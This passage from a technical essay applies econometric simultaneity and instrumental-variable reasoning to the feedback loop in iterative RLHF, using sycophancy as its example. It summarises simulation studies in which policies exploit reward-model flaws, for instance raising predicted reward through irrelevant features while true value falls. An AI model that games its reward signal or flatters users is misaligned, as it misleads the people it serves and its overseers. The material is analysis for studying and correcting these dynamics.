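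There is an obvious objection to these equations. They have y and d determining each other at the same moment, whereas a periodic pipeline collects each round's data before it trains the new policy. With t as the number of the round, a more faithful version is

$$d_t = b\,y_{t-1} + v_t$$

$$y_t = a\,d_t + u_t$$

The data in round t depend on the previous policy, whose behaviour depends on earlier values of u and v. If u takes an independent value each round and is unrelated to v, then d_t is unrelated to u_t. The slope of y on d then tends to the true effect, 0.5, however strong the feedback is.

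Economists argued about the same objection for two decades. In 1944, Haavelmo called it a "most dangerous" but common procedure to "fit each equation separately" when the variables satisfy several equations at once. He objected because economists mostly observe an economy passively and can't run separate experiments on buyers and sellers. An economist who could set the price and watch what buyers did could fit the demand equation on its own.

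The Swedish statistician Herman Wold thought economists had been too quick to give up on ordinary regression. Bentzel and Hansen (1953), in *Om simultanitet i ekonomiska modeller* (On simultaneity in economic models), describe his view that economic relations are usually recursive. In a recursive system, also called a causal chain, the variables can be ordered so that each depends only on earlier ones. For example, a seller sets a price, buyers respond, and the seller then adjusts the price. Under the usual assumptions about disturbances, regression recovers each link, so Wold considered the method "essentially sound".

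Wold and Strotz (1960), in *Recursive vs. Nonrecursive Systems*, later proposed interpreting simultaneous equations causally, as an approximation to an underlying causal chain or as a description of its equilibrium. Strotz (1960), in *Interdependence As a Specification Error*, analysed the error this approximation introduces when a modeller treats a short delay as no delay. Basmann (1963), in *The Causal Interpretation of Non-Triangular Systems of Economic Relations*, rejected the stronger claim that only systems of Wold's type can be causal, and constructed a counter-example. For the RLHF loop, this last dispute matters less than the narrower question of when regression gives the right slope.

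Haavelmo and Wold had debated that question at a conference in Uppsala in 1954. Haavelmo's paper, *Structural Models and Econometrics*, remained unpublished until 2015. In its appendix, he accepts Wold's order of events but shows that regression can still fail. An outside event, such as a newspaper report of a threat of war, influences the price that sellers set. Buyers then respond to the price, but they have read the same report, which also affects their demand. Everything happens in sequence, yet the price is correlated with the unobserved causes of demand. Haavelmo thought that lags would not easily explain away such shared events. Wold replied that the reasoning behind simultaneous systems "remains as obscure as ever". Of the two prominent economists who commented, Richard Stone sided with Haavelmo and Henri Theil with Wold.

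A training project could have the same problem. Suppose newspapers run stories about flattering chatbots. The raters read them and start marking flattery down, which lowers v. In the same round, the developer adds fine-tuning examples in which the model corrects users, which lowers u. The data still come before the policy, but a single event has affected both. If u and v have a correlation of 0.25 and the other numbers stay the same, the slope in the sequential system is 0.62 instead of 0.5.

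Fisher, in *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, calls it "extremely restrictive" to assume that the error terms in a model of a whole economy are uncorrelated with each other. Every model leaves out some variables, which end up in the error terms, and some events will affect many equations at once. Graddy and Kennedy likewise recommend regression for a recursive market only when the error terms are uncorrelated across the two equations.

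Wold has the stronger argument about timing, since a periodic pipeline runs in order and its software can log every step. But besides this order, regression needs the causes in u to be new each round and separate from those in v, which logs can't guarantee.

### Causes that outlast a round

Even without shared events, the sequential regression fails if u persists. Suppose u and v are again unrelated, but each round's u is half of the previous round's plus a fresh shock, so its autocorrelation, ρ, is 0.5. Whatever made the last policy agreeable then still has part of its effect. It raised y_{t−1}, which raised d_t, and it also raises y_t directly.

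To find the size of the error, let C be the covariance between the last policy's behaviour and the current u. Only the persistent part of u can contribute to it, so C is ρ times the covariance between y and u in the same round. That same-round covariance is var(u) plus ab times C, because y_t contains u_t directly and also contains ab times y_{t−1}. Solving the two relations gives

$$C = \frac{\rho\,\text{var}(u)}{1 - ab\rho} = \frac{0.5}{1 - 0.2} = 0.625$$

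The covariance of d_t with u_t is b times C, which is 0.5. The variance of d comes from the variance of y:

$$\text{var}(y) = \frac{a^2\,\text{var}(v) + \text{var}(u) + 2ab\,C}{1 - a^2b^2} = \frac{0.25 + 1 + 0.5}{0.84} \approx 2.08$$

$$\text{var}(d) = b^2\,\text{var}(y) + \text{var}(v) \approx 2.33$$

The slope therefore tends to 0.5 + 0.5/2.33, or about 0.71, which is most of the way back to the simultaneous system's 0.79. With ρ at 0.9, the slope is about 0.90, worse than in the simultaneous system.

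In real pipelines, u can persist for many reasons. For example, successive policies often come from the same base model, and if that model tends to agree with people, the tendency can carry over to all of them. An exactly constant influence doesn't bias the estimate within a single project, because the regression compares each round with the project's average. It does cause bias when an analyst pools several projects, because a project whose base model tends to agree with people has a high y in every round and, through the feedback, a high d as well. Changing the base model halfway through a project also causes bias, since every later round inherits the change.

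The training prompts may also stay the same for several rounds. If users state their opinions in many of them, the policy gets more practice at agreeing or disagreeing. If raters judge responses to those prompts, the choice of prompts affects v as well as u.

Written guidelines can last for months. Persistence in v alone does not bias the regression, so this would not matter if the guidelines affected only the raters. But the staff who write the fine-tuning examples may follow the same document. A revision that placed more value on warmth would then change the comparisons and also change the policy separately, through the fine-tuning examples.

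Another source of persistence is the behaviour that each policy inherits from the last, which adds a term to the equation:

$$y_t = a\,d_t + c\,y_{t-1} + e_t$$

Here c is the share of behaviour that carries over and e_t is a fresh shock. Regressing y on d alone leaves out y_{t−1}, which affects both y and d. If c is 0.5, as in the four-round example, and b is still 0.8, the slope is about 1.0, twice the true effect.

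Staff who react to results can bias the estimate in the opposite direction. Suppose that after an agreeable policy the team adds fine-tuning examples that correct users, which lowers the next y by 0.3 points for every point of excess agreement. If nothing else carries over, c is −0.3 and the slope falls to about 0.33. A project that reuses old policies and also corrects their faults has both biases, and the net direction depends on which is stronger, so an analyst can't safely assume that the true effect is below the estimate.

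Some of this is curable with ordinary regression. If behaviour carries over in the simple way just described, adding the last policy's y to the regression removes the bias. For the persistent u of the earlier calculation, the analyst can use the fact that last round's u equals y_{t−1} − a d_{t−1}. Substituting this gives

$$y_t = a\,d_t + \rho\,y_{t-1} - \rho a\,d_{t-1} + e_t$$

A regression that includes last round's behaviour and last round's data then recovers a.

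The correction works only if u fades at a constant rate and its new shocks are unrelated to v. Guidelines that last five rounds and then disappear don't fade at a constant rate, and no amount of history removes the effect of an event that hits the raters and the fine-tuning staff in the same round. Histories are also short. Even Meta's 15 versions aren't much for estimating three coefficients and an average, let alone for checking how u persists.

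Retraining more often makes u more persistent from one round to the next, because less has time to change. A company will rarely replace its base model, prompts or guidelines within five hours. A similar issue came up in the economists' debate. Strotz had argued that shrinking the delay in a causal chain to zero does not justify the usual estimators for simultaneous systems. Fisher mentions Gorman's suggestion that it does if the disturbances change continuously over time. On that view, a loop with very short rounds and slowly changing causes presents the same problem as a simultaneous one, even though each step still comes after the last.

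### When several rounds become one data point

The sequential argument also depends on having a record of each round. Many analysts have something coarser, such as average behaviour and average data for each release. Suppose a release covers n rounds, and let capital letters stand for sums over those rounds. Adding up the sequential equations gives

$$Y = a\,D + U$$

$$D = b\,(Y + y_0 - y_n) + V$$

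where y_0 is the behaviour of the policy that started the release and y_n that of the policy that finished it. When n is large, those two terms are small next to Y, and what remains is the simultaneous system. Policies in the middle of the release have influenced data that the analyst counts in the same period.

Bentzel and Hansen found this in 1953 with national income. In their example, each short period's consumption depends on the previous period's income, so causation runs strictly one way. When the periods are added up into a year, consumption depends on the same year's income, which includes consumption. They concluded that a fully specified model of the economy can always be recursive, but that economists often have to use simultaneous equations because of the statistics available. Fisher agreed that causation running in sequence proves little when the data are averages over a much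 longer period than the causes take to act.

The size of the effect follows from the two sequential equations. The table uses the same invented values as before and makes u independent across rounds, so a round-by-round regression would give exactly the right answer.

| Rounds in each release | Slope of average y on average d |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.77 |
| 144 | 0.79 |

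Two rounds per release produce half of the full bias. The last row corresponds to a month of retraining every five hours, about as fast as Cursor updates Composer. In each cycle, Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version, turns their reactions into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it if the results are good. For Tab, deploying a new version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours at the time of Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain's report, when most other providers released a new model every few months.

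Cursor hurries because its training method is valid only for data from the version being adjusted. The company therefore has a timestamped history with a separate entry for each version, and can analyse the loop in the order it happened. A monthly summary would lose that order.

Someone outside a company usually tests only the finished model, which changes the error again. Suppose they know the average data lean over a release of 14 rounds, as with Llama 2, and compare it with the behaviour of the last policy alone. The last round's u cannot have affected any of that release's data, so the bias from feedback disappears. But the average mixes the final round's data with 13 rounds of older data, which in this system affect the last policy only through the feedback. Over many such releases the slope would tend to about 0.38. With a true effect of 0.5, the same loop can thus yield an estimate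 of nearly 0.8 if the analyst averages behaviour over the release, or under 0.4 if they measure it only at the end.

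## How strong is the feedback in experiments that run the loop?

The bias in a regression of behaviour on data depends on the feedback coefficient b, and all the values of b so far have been invented. It is hard to measure b in a real project, because nobody can rerun a year of rating with a different policy. Several groups have built simulated loops that they can rerun, with a fixed program supplying the preferences. None of them reports b, but their results show that the feedback exists and suggest what strengthens or weakens it.

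### A larger model in place of the raters

Wolf and colleagues ran the loop for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the latest policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model chose the better response in each pair. This "gold" model stood in for human raters, so its scores count as the truth. They then trained a much smaller reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, on these comparisons and updated the policy against it for 6,000 steps. Most conditions had eight random seeds.

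In the first round, training eventually made the policy worse. Its gold score fell below zero once its KL divergence from the starting policy passed about 200, which is a very large change. By the fourth round, the gold score stayed positive even at high divergences. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and a small gap remained between the trained reward model's scores and the gold model's.

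One condition comes close to isolating the feedback. Each reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned only from the latest round's 1,000 comparisons, and each policy started again from the original policy. Little differed between rounds one and four except which policy had written the responses, yet the collapse disappeared. The policy's behaviour evidently changed the data in a way that affected the result, so b is probably not zero. The feedback also seems to have been corrective, because the policy's bad outputs lost in the comparisons, which trained the next reward model to score them lower. This condition had only four seeds, and the team designed it to compare ways of handling data, not to measure feedback.

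Pooling the data from all rounds gave the best results and helped most at divergences between 50 and 200. But by round four the pooled set contained 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000, so the advantage could have come from the extra quantity or from the mix of old and new data. When the team drew a fixed number of comparisons equally from every round, the results were only slightly better than with the latest round alone, which suggests that quantity explains most of the advantage.

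Pooling also spreads the feedback over time. In round four, the latest policy generated only a quarter of the pooled comparisons. If the reward model responds to the average lean of the pool, a change in that policy's behaviour has roughly a quarter of its usual effect at first, but it keeps affecting every later round. A regression that includes only the last round's behaviour would omit the effects of earlier rounds.

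Carrying the policy over between rounds was harmful on balance in these experiments. When each round sampled from all the data so far, policies that restarted from the original improved every round. Policies that continued from the previous round deteriorated again in round two, and their average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Starting from a blend of earlier policies gave steady improvement, but the worst seeds didn't recover. Restarting sets c, the carry-over term in the earlier equations, to zero. If a project doesn't restart, its log contains persistence through both the data and the policy's parameters.

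Wolf and colleagues connect their loop to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later learn from. A theorem in that field guarantees that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. They note that RLHF generally violates this condition, since a slight change in the reward model can produce a very different policy. In the linear loop of the previous section, the equivalent condition is that ab lies between −1 and 1. If a is 0.5, the loop settles for any b between −2 and 2.

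### The term that ordinary training leaves out

*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) derives a formula for the policy's influence on the next reward model. The policy has parameters θ and the reward model has parameters φ. The policy update maximises J(θ, φ), the average reward minus the KL penalty. Retraining the reward model gives φ*(θ), the value of φ that minimises its loss, L(θ, φ). This loss depends on θ because the policy generates the responses.

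An ordinary policy update treats φ as fixed. An update that allowed for retraining would follow the full derivative, which has two terms:

$$\frac{d}{d\theta}\,J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial \phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}$$

The second term contains the feedback. Its last factor is the movement of the retrained reward model when the policy changes a little. At the minimum of L, the slope of the loss with respect to φ is zero, and it has to stay zero as θ changes. Differentiating that condition gives

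$$\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}$$

where H is the Hessian of the loss with respect to φ. The paper calls the whole second term the parameter-steering term.

Including it turns out to be the same as ordinary training with an adjusted score for each response A:

$$\tilde r(A) = r(A) - \bar g^{\top} H^{-1}\nabla \ell_A$$

Here ∇ℓ_A is the gradient of the reward model's loss on A, and ḡ is the gradient of the average score of the policy's responses. The added term is an influence function of the kind used to find bad labels. It estimates how much training the reward model on A would raise that average score. If the reward model overrates A, training on A usually lowers the average, so the adjusted score is below the original. The paper derives this first for individually rated responses and then extends it to preference comparisons.

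A linear example shows what can go wrong without the extra term. Let a response be a list of numbers, y, and let the reward model score it as w·y, where w is a list of weights. With a penalty on the size of y, the best response points in the same direction as w. Retraining on that response adds a multiple of y to w, which changes the length of w but not its direction. However long the loop runs, the policy never tries another direction, so the log contains no data from which the reward model could learn whether another would be better. Under the paper's assumptions, the loop also settles at a point that is not the best even along the one direction it tries.

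### Results from toy loops and a small language model

Gauthier and colleagues propose adding the missing term back with an adjustable weight. Because H is too expensive to invert for a large model, their simplified version ignores it and considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. If the reward model learns by minimising squared error, the correction is

$$-\,\bigl(r(A)-U(A)\bigr)\,\lVert\nabla r(A)\rVert^2$$

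where U(A) is the response's true value. Suppose, with invented numbers, that response A scores 2.0 but is worth 1.0, while B scores 1.7 and is worth 1.9. If the squared gradient is 1 and the correction has a weight of 0.5, the adjusted scores are 1.5 and 1.8, so training now favours B.

U is unknown in real projects, so the paper's second version, called lookahead, estimates the error from the reward model's most recent update. If that update lowered a response's score, the score was probably too high.

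In the first toy experiment, a response was a list of 50 numbers, only three of which affected its true value. Over 300 rounds, ordinary training increasingly used the other 47 to raise the predicted reward, and the true value fell. With the simplified correction, which had access to U, the policy ended close to the ideal. A second experiment used a small neural network as the reward model and ran for 4,000 rounds with five seeds. Ordinary training again fell short of the best response, while corrected training came close to it.

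The failure depended heavily on the reward model's size and on how many past responses stayed in its training data. Replacing the network's two layers of 32 units with two layers of 256 largely eliminated the failure. Keeping every past response let ordinary training approach the best response, but keeping only the latest 1, 50 or 500 did not reliably help. This is consistent with the advantage of pooling in the four-round experiment. The derivation also assumes that the reward model's loss curves upwards in every direction, which was false at all 81 checkpoints the team examined. Even so, the exact and simplified corrections pushed the policy in nearly the same direction.

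The language-model experiment was small enough to run on a laptop. The policy was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, and a frozen copy of the same model supplied the true preferences. In each of 500 rounds, the policy wrote eight responses to one prompt, and the team trained it on the highest-scoring one. The frozen copy then judged that response against one of its own, which gave the reward model one new comparison. Only the reward model's final layer could change. The toy results suggest that this restriction makes failure more likely.

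The team compared the finished models on 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, with Qwen3.5-9B as the judge. With ties excluded, the simplified correction beat ordinary training 63.2 per cent of the time. The lookahead version won 54.6 per cent, with 242 wins, 201 losses and 374 ties. The team did only one training run for each method.

The 63.2 per cent figure is hard to interpret because the simplified correction uses the true preferences to choose responses, and ordinary training does not. In this experiment, a response's true value is how probable it is under the frozen copy, so the correction probably also keeps the policy near its starting point. Some of the corrected model's answers only declined to give information, and a judge instructed to penalise confident falsehoods may have favoured them.

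The lookahead comparison is fairer, and it provides modest evidence that allowing for the feedback helps (one-sided p = 0.029). It doesn't measure how strong the feedback is, because every run retrained the reward model on the policy's outputs. Measuring that would require a comparison run without the policy's outputs in the data.

### A study in which new data hardly mattered

*RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the regenerated-data effect that removing one training record has on the policy several rounds later. The estimate combines an optimisation part, which follows the change in the policy's parameters through the later updates with the data frozen, and a sampling part, which accounts for the different records the altered policy would have produced.

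With a single parameter and one update per round, their recursion reduces to

$$\Delta_{t+1} = (1-\eta h)\,\Delta_t - \eta s\,\Delta_t$$

Here Δ_t is the change in the parameter at round t, η is the learning rate, h is the curvature of the training loss, and s measures how strongly new records respond to the policy. The first term is the optimisation part and the second is the sampling part. In an invented example, h is 2 and s is 1. With η at 0.01, a change shrinks to 86 per cent of its original size over five rounds, compared with 90 per cent from the optimisation part alone. With η at 0.1, it shrinks to 17 per cent, compared with 33 per cent from the optimisation part alone, so leaving out the sampling part nearly doubles the estimate of the change that remains.

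The paper also proves a limit on the sampling part. Relative to an upper limit on the optimisation part, its contribution over n later rounds is at most

$$(e\,n)^{\alpha} - 1$$

where α increases with the learning rate and with the sensitivity of the policy's outputs to its parameters. Over ten rounds this is 39 per cent if α is 0.1, but about 2,600 per cent if α is 1, which is no reassurance at all. The proof also assumes that the learning rate falls steadily after the round with the removed record.

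The team tested the two estimates on Ant and HalfCheetah, standard tasks in which a simulated body learns to move. They removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records from two-round training runs, retrained 32 times without each subset, and let the altered policy collect new data. They then checked how well each estimate ranked the subsets by their actual effect. On Ant, the rank correlation was 0.191 with the optimisation part alone and 0.192 with both parts. On HalfCheetah, it was 0.218 either way.

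The sampling part seemed to matter more on FrozenLake, a small grid navigation task. The correlation between estimated and actual effects of removing single records rose from 0.461 to 0.687 when the estimates included it. The standard error on 0.461 is 0.161, so chance could explain some of the difference. The learning rate on FrozenLake was 50 times higher than on the other two tasks, and the loss had much less curvature. Liu and colleagues combine these quantities with the policy's sensitivity into a diagnostic ratio, which was about 18,000 times higher on FrozenLake than on Ant.

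Even on Ant and HalfCheetah, the matching scores don't show that new data had little effect. If regenerating the data had doubled every subset's effect, the subsets' ranking and the correlation would have stayed the same. Both estimates also left most of the variation unexplained. The ranking may be enough for a developer choosing which records to discard, but forecasting how far a policy will drift requires the size of the effect.

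In the paper's language-model experiment, GPT-Neo 2.7B learned to write less toxic text over 300 rounds. Discarding records with harmful scores sped up training more than threefold. Those scores came from the optimisation part alone, so the result shows that the filter is useful but doesn't compare the two parts.

### How far the findings conflict

| Experiment | Rounds | Source of true preferences or reward | Reward model retrained? | Policy's learning rate |
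|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | 4 | 7-billion-parameter reward model | Yes | 0.000001 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, linear toy | 300 | Formula | Yes | 0.02 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, neural-network toy | 4,000 | Formula | Yes | 0.05, falling to 0.001 |
| Gauthier and colleagues, Llama-3.2-1B | 500 | Frozen copy of the policy | Yes, final layer only | 0.00002 |
| Liu and colleagues, Ant and HalfCheetah | 2 | Fixed rules of the simulator | No | 0.0001 |
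| Liu and colleagues, FrozenLake | 2 | Fixed rules of the game | No | 0.005 |
| Liu and colleagues, toxicity | 300 | Fixed classifier | No | 0.000005 |

The results conflict less than they appear to, because the experiments include different parts of the feedback loop. On Ant, changing the policy changes which situations it gets into, but the same movement in the same situation always earns the same reward. In an RLHF loop, changing the policy also changes the reward model, and the steering term describes this additional effect, so a test with a fixed reward cannot show whether the effect is weak.

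Two rounds also leave little time for feedback to build up, since the altered policy collects new data only once. The learning rates in the table aren't enough to determine how strong the feedback is, because their effect depends on the model and on the number of updates in a round. The four-round experiment had the lowest learning rate, yet its policies moved extremely far from their starting point in a single round.

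Researchers still disagree about whether developers can usually ignore the sampling part. Liu and colleagues say it is often small in the cases they study but leave open when it becomes dominant. A direct test would repeat their removal experiment in a loop with a retrained reward model and compare the sizes of the effects as well as their ranking.

### What can be said about b

The steering formula doesn't isolate b. Its factor dφ*/dθ combines the policy's effect on the data, which b measures, with the data's effect on the reward model, which is the first half of the one-round effect a. In the toy loop, for example, the improvement from a larger network could come entirely from the data's effect on the reward model.

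A researcher could measure b directly by taking two saved policies that agree with false claims at different rates, having both respond to the same prompts, and using the same program to judge the responses. Dividing the difference in data lean by the difference in agreement rate would give an estimate of b. Wolf and colleagues had everything needed for this kind of comparison, but they studied overall quality and so reported gold scores.

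The corrective feedback in the experiment may not extend to sycophancy. It arose because the gold model gave low scores to outputs that the smaller reward model overrated. If human raters prefer agreeable answers, new comparisons won't correct a policy that agrees too much.

Feedback can also occur without new information about preferences. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) updates a reward model at every training step on pairs that the reward model has labelled itself. The highest-scoring response in a group becomes the winner and the lowest-scoring one becomes the loser. Such labels can make the reward model more confident, but no outside source corrects them. A version that updated only the final layer this way did little better than ordinary reinforcement learning. The full method, which also gives the reward model the policy's internal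 activations, raised win rates on AlpacaEval 2 by 5.2 to 8.0 per cent.

### A test with a known answer

A simulated loop would be a fair test of an instrumental estimate because the experimenter can measure the true effect without the instrument. The rater is a program, so the experimenter can return to any round, raise the data lean by 10 points, and measure the change in the next policy. Averaging that change over many seeds gives the one-round effect, and keeping the increase in place for all later rounds gives the long-run effect. An analyst would then try to recover both effects using only the logs of ordinary runs and a record of the instrument. Comparing a plain regression on those logs with the true effects would show how much bias the instrument had to remove.

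The experimenter could also introduce known problems, such as a guideline that changes both the preference labels and the fine-tuning examples for several rounds. The experimenter could even violate the exclusion restriction on purpose, for example by making the instrument also shorten the policy's answers, and see how far the estimate moves.

The computing time is manageable at small scale. A four-round run by Wolf and colleagues took about 35 hours per seed on one A100 processor, plus about 18 hours of scoring by the gold model. Gauthier and colleagues needed about ten hours for their whole language-model experiment. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes another loop that might be suitable. It has four rounds of 400 simulated conversations, and a model fitted to the logged conversations supplies the reward for the next update.

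These simulations are easier than reality in some respects. In both RLHF loops with an outside judge, the preferences come from a single score for each response, so one set of scores can explain the preference in every pair. That removes the dependence on the policy's mix of responses that Munos and colleagues identified, though an experimenter could restore it by using a judge with circular preferences. Raters who tire of flattery or reinterpret their instructions after seeing the policy's answers would be harder to simulate, and an instrument that works when the judge is a fixed program could still fail with them.

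## How does an instrument separate the two directions of influence?

An instrument avoids the bias in plain regression by adding variation to the data lean d that the policy did not cause, and the estimate uses only that variation. Suppose a developer flips a coin before each round to choose between two sets of instructions for the raters. One set makes them slightly more favourable to agreeable answers, and the instrument z is 1 in rounds that use it and 0 in the others. Assume for now that the instructions change nothing else.

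### The ratio of two effects

The instrument appears in the data equation and not in the behaviour equation:

$$y = a\,d + u$$

$$d = b\,y + c\,z + v$$

From here on, c is the strength of the instrument, meaning how far it shifts d before any feedback. Solving the two equations gives

$$y = \frac{ac\,z + a\,v + u}{1-ab}, \qquad d = \frac{c\,z + v + b\,u}{1-ab}$$

Economists call this version the reduced form. Switching z from 0 to 1 raises d by c/(1 − ab) and y by ac/(1 − ab). The feedback amplifies both changes by the same factor, so dividing one by the other removes it. The coin makes z unrelated to u and v, which therefore drop out as well:

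$$\frac{\text{cov}(z,y)}{\text{cov}(z,d)} = a$$

With the earlier invented values of 0.5 for a and 0.8 for b, and with c at 0.1, the favourable instructions raise the data lean by 16.7 points and the agreement rate by 8.3 points. Dividing the rise in agreement by the rise in data lean gives 0.5, the value of a, whereas the fitted line gave 0.79.

For an on/off instrument, the estimate is the difference in average y between the two kinds of round, divided by the difference in average d. At the Fulton fish market, Imbens finds that the logarithm of the price was 0.34 higher on stormy days and the logarithm of the quantity was 0.36 lower. Dividing the unrounded quantity difference by the unrounded price difference gives the −1.08 quoted earlier.

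Two-stage least squares is another way to get the same answer. The first stage regresses d on z and keeps the predicted values, which here are the average lean under each set of instructions. The second stage regresses y on those predictions instead of on the actual lean. The predictions depend only on z, so they don't carry the influence of u. Its advantage is that the first stage can combine several instruments into one prediction, and both stages can include other outside variables, such as the mix of prompts. Using predictions from a curved first-stage model, such as logistic regression, in the second stage gives the right answer only in special cases, though an analyst might prefer such a model because d is a share between 0 and 1.

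A fresh coin flip also solves the problems that made regression fail in the sequential loop, because the flip is unrelated to anything that happened before it. The regression slopes in the table are the ones worked out earlier, without the instrument's extra variation. The last column comes from adding z to the same equations.

| Source of the problem | Plain regression | Fresh coin flip as instrument |
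|---|---|---|
| Data and behaviour determine each other at once | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Half of each round's u persists into the next | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Outside events affect both u and v | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Half of behaviour carries over to the next policy | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Staff correct an agreeable policy in the next round | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| The record contains only averages over ten rounds | 0.77 | 0.50 |

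### Which equation an instrument identifies

In the simultaneous system, shifting the data identifies the effect of data on behaviour but not b, because every change that z produces in y and d lies along the line with slope a. To estimate b, the developer needs a variable w that shifts behaviour alone, perhaps a random change to the fine-tuning examples that raters never see. The ratio cov(w, d)/cov(w, y) then equals b. Weather likewise identifies only the demand side of the fish market, and Imbens points out that estimating the supply curve would normally require something that shifts demand without directly affecting supply.

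Econometrics textbooks express this as two conditions. Let G be the number of endogenous variables on the right-hand side of an equation, and K the number of outside variables that appear elsewhere in the system but not in that equation. The order condition is

$$K \ge G$$

The behaviour equation contains d and leaves out z, so K and G are both 1. The data equation contains y and leaves out nothing, so K is 0 and no method can recover b from these variables.

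The order condition only counts variables. The rank condition also requires the excluded variables to move the endogenous ones in enough independent ways. In symbols, the matrix of their effects must have rank G. With one of each, this just means that c isn't zero. The condition is more demanding when one number doesn't describe the data well enough, as in the experiments by Pan and colleagues, where the data lean would have been identical for training sets with very different results. Suppose behaviour depends on the lean and also on how much longer the winning responses are. The developer then needs at least two instruments. If c_ij is the effect of instrument j on data summary i, the rank condition is

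$$c_{11}c_{22} - c_{12}c_{21} \neq 0$$

If the first instrument raises the lean by 10 points and the length gap by 20 words, and the second raises them by 5 points and 10 words, the order condition holds but the rank condition fails. The second instrument has exactly half the first's effect on both variables, so it can't help separate the effect of lean from the effect of length.

In a sequential loop, the previous round's coin flip can serve as w, the instrument that b requires. The flip changed that round's policy, and this round's raters judge that policy's responses. With the values used here, a flip raises the agreement rate by 5 points in its own round and the lean of the data by 4 points in the next, and the ratio, 4/5, equals b. The old flip must affect the new data in no other way, so this would not work if the developer pooled old comparisons with new ones or if raters kept following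 the old instructions.

### Following one shift through later rounds

With the instrument added, the equations of the sequential loop are

$$d_t = b\,y_{t-1} + c\,z_t + v_t$$

$$y_t = a\,d_t + u_t$$

An analyst can compare later behaviour between rounds that followed one result of the coin and rounds that followed the other. The effect h rounds after the flip is

$$\frac{\text{cov}(z_t,\,y_{t+h})}{\text{cov}(z_t,\,d_t)} = a\,(ab)^h$$

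The table follows a single flip, with a at 0.5, b at 0.8 and c at 0.1.

| Rounds after the flip | Rise in data lean (points) | Rise in agreement rate (points) | Effect per point of the first shift | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.81 |

The effects of one push, summed over all rounds, come to a/(1 − ab), or 0.83. This is also the long-run effect of a permanent push, because a permanent push is the same as a new push in every round. The first four rounds account for 97 per cent of the sum here. With stronger feedback or carry-over, the effects would last longer.

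The denominator has to be the shift in the first round. If the developer kept the favourable instructions permanently, the lean would eventually rise by 16.7 points and the agreement rate by 8.3. Dividing 8.3 by 16.7 gives 0.5 again, which is the one-round effect. An analyst who mistook it for the long-run effect would underestimate the drift.

These are regenerated-data effects, since actual policies write the later responses and raters judge them. In the earlier four-round example, where half of behaviour carried over and b was 0.4, the estimate two rounds after the flip would be 0.245, which matches the 2.45 points calculated there for a 10-point shift. A coin flip in a running loop can't be used to estimate the frozen-data effect, because that requires retraining on an altered record.

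*Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Causal Effects in Macroeconomics Using External Instruments* (Stock and Watson, 2018) sets out the conditions for tracing effects over time in this way. The instrument must be unrelated to the unobserved causes of the outcome in its own period and in earlier and later ones, unless suitable control variables remove the connection. A coin flip is unrelated to earlier causes by construction, but whether it is unrelated to later ones depends on why the staff change the training data. If they see an agreeable policy and add examples of correcting users, their response is part of the effect. If they add the examples because they know which instructions the raters had, the flip affects behaviour by a separate route.

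### When the instrument outlasts a round

If a share r of behaviour carries over from one policy to the next, the behaviour equation becomes

$$y_t = a\,d_t + r\,y_{t-1} + u_t$$

A fresh coin flip each round still identifies *a* for that round, but an instrument that persists across rounds does not. Suppose the developer assigns a team of raters at random but keeps it for several rounds. The current team then probably also judged the last policy's training data. Part of that policy's behaviour passes directly to the new policy, so the choice of team affects the outcome through a second path that bypasses the new data.

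If ρ is the correlation between one round's z and the next, the covariance of z_t with y_{t−1} is ρ times its covariance with y_t. Substituting this into the behaviour equation gives

$$\text{estimate} \;\to\; \frac{a}{1-\rho r}$$

*Identifying Causal Effects using Instrumental Time Series* (Thams, Søndergaard and colleagues, 2022) proves this result for a broader class of linear systems. With a and r both at 0.5, the estimate is 0.67 if ρ is 0.5 and 0.91 if ρ is 0.9. The estimate is correct only when the instrument doesn't persist or behaviour doesn't carry over.

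Thams and colleagues offer two corrections. The analyst can control for the previous value of the instrument z, which leaves only the part of z that is new this round. Alternatively, the analyst can treat the last policy's behaviour as a second endogenous variable and use both the current and earlier values of z as instruments. Thams and colleagues prove that using enough past values satisfies the rank condition for almost every possible set of coefficients.

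Controlling for the last round's data and behaviour doesn't correct the problem, though it appears simpler. The last policy may have been agreeable because its raters favoured agreement or because u was high. Among equally agreeable past policies, those whose raters favoured agreement must therefore have had a lower u on average. Controlling for past behaviour thus correlates the old instrument with the old u, and if both persist, their current values are correlated too.

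Persistence in the instrument also distorts estimates of effects on later rounds. Picchetti (2026), in *Randomization Inference for Dynamic Causal Effects in Short Panels with Autoregressive Instruments*, studies environmental enforcement in the Brazilian Amazon, where clouds hide illegal deforestation from satellites. Cloud cover in one period predicts cloud cover in the next, so an estimate of enforcement's effect several periods later also includes the effects of enforcement in other periods. Using only the unpredictable part of cloud cover removes the effects of earlier enforcement but not of later enforcement, because unexpected clouds in one period also make clouds in the next more likely.

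In the sequential loop with no carry-over, the next-round effect should be 0.20. If ρ is 0.5, an unexpected change in z raises the next round's z by half as much, which adds 0.25 and brings the estimate to 0.45. *Dynamic Effects of Persistent Shocks* (2020) describes controlling for the instrument's later values as well, as a remedy when the instrument inherits its persistence from the underlying disturbance. A new coin flip in every round makes all these corrections unnecessary, and the analyst doesn't need to know ρ or r.

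### What a false exclusion restriction costs

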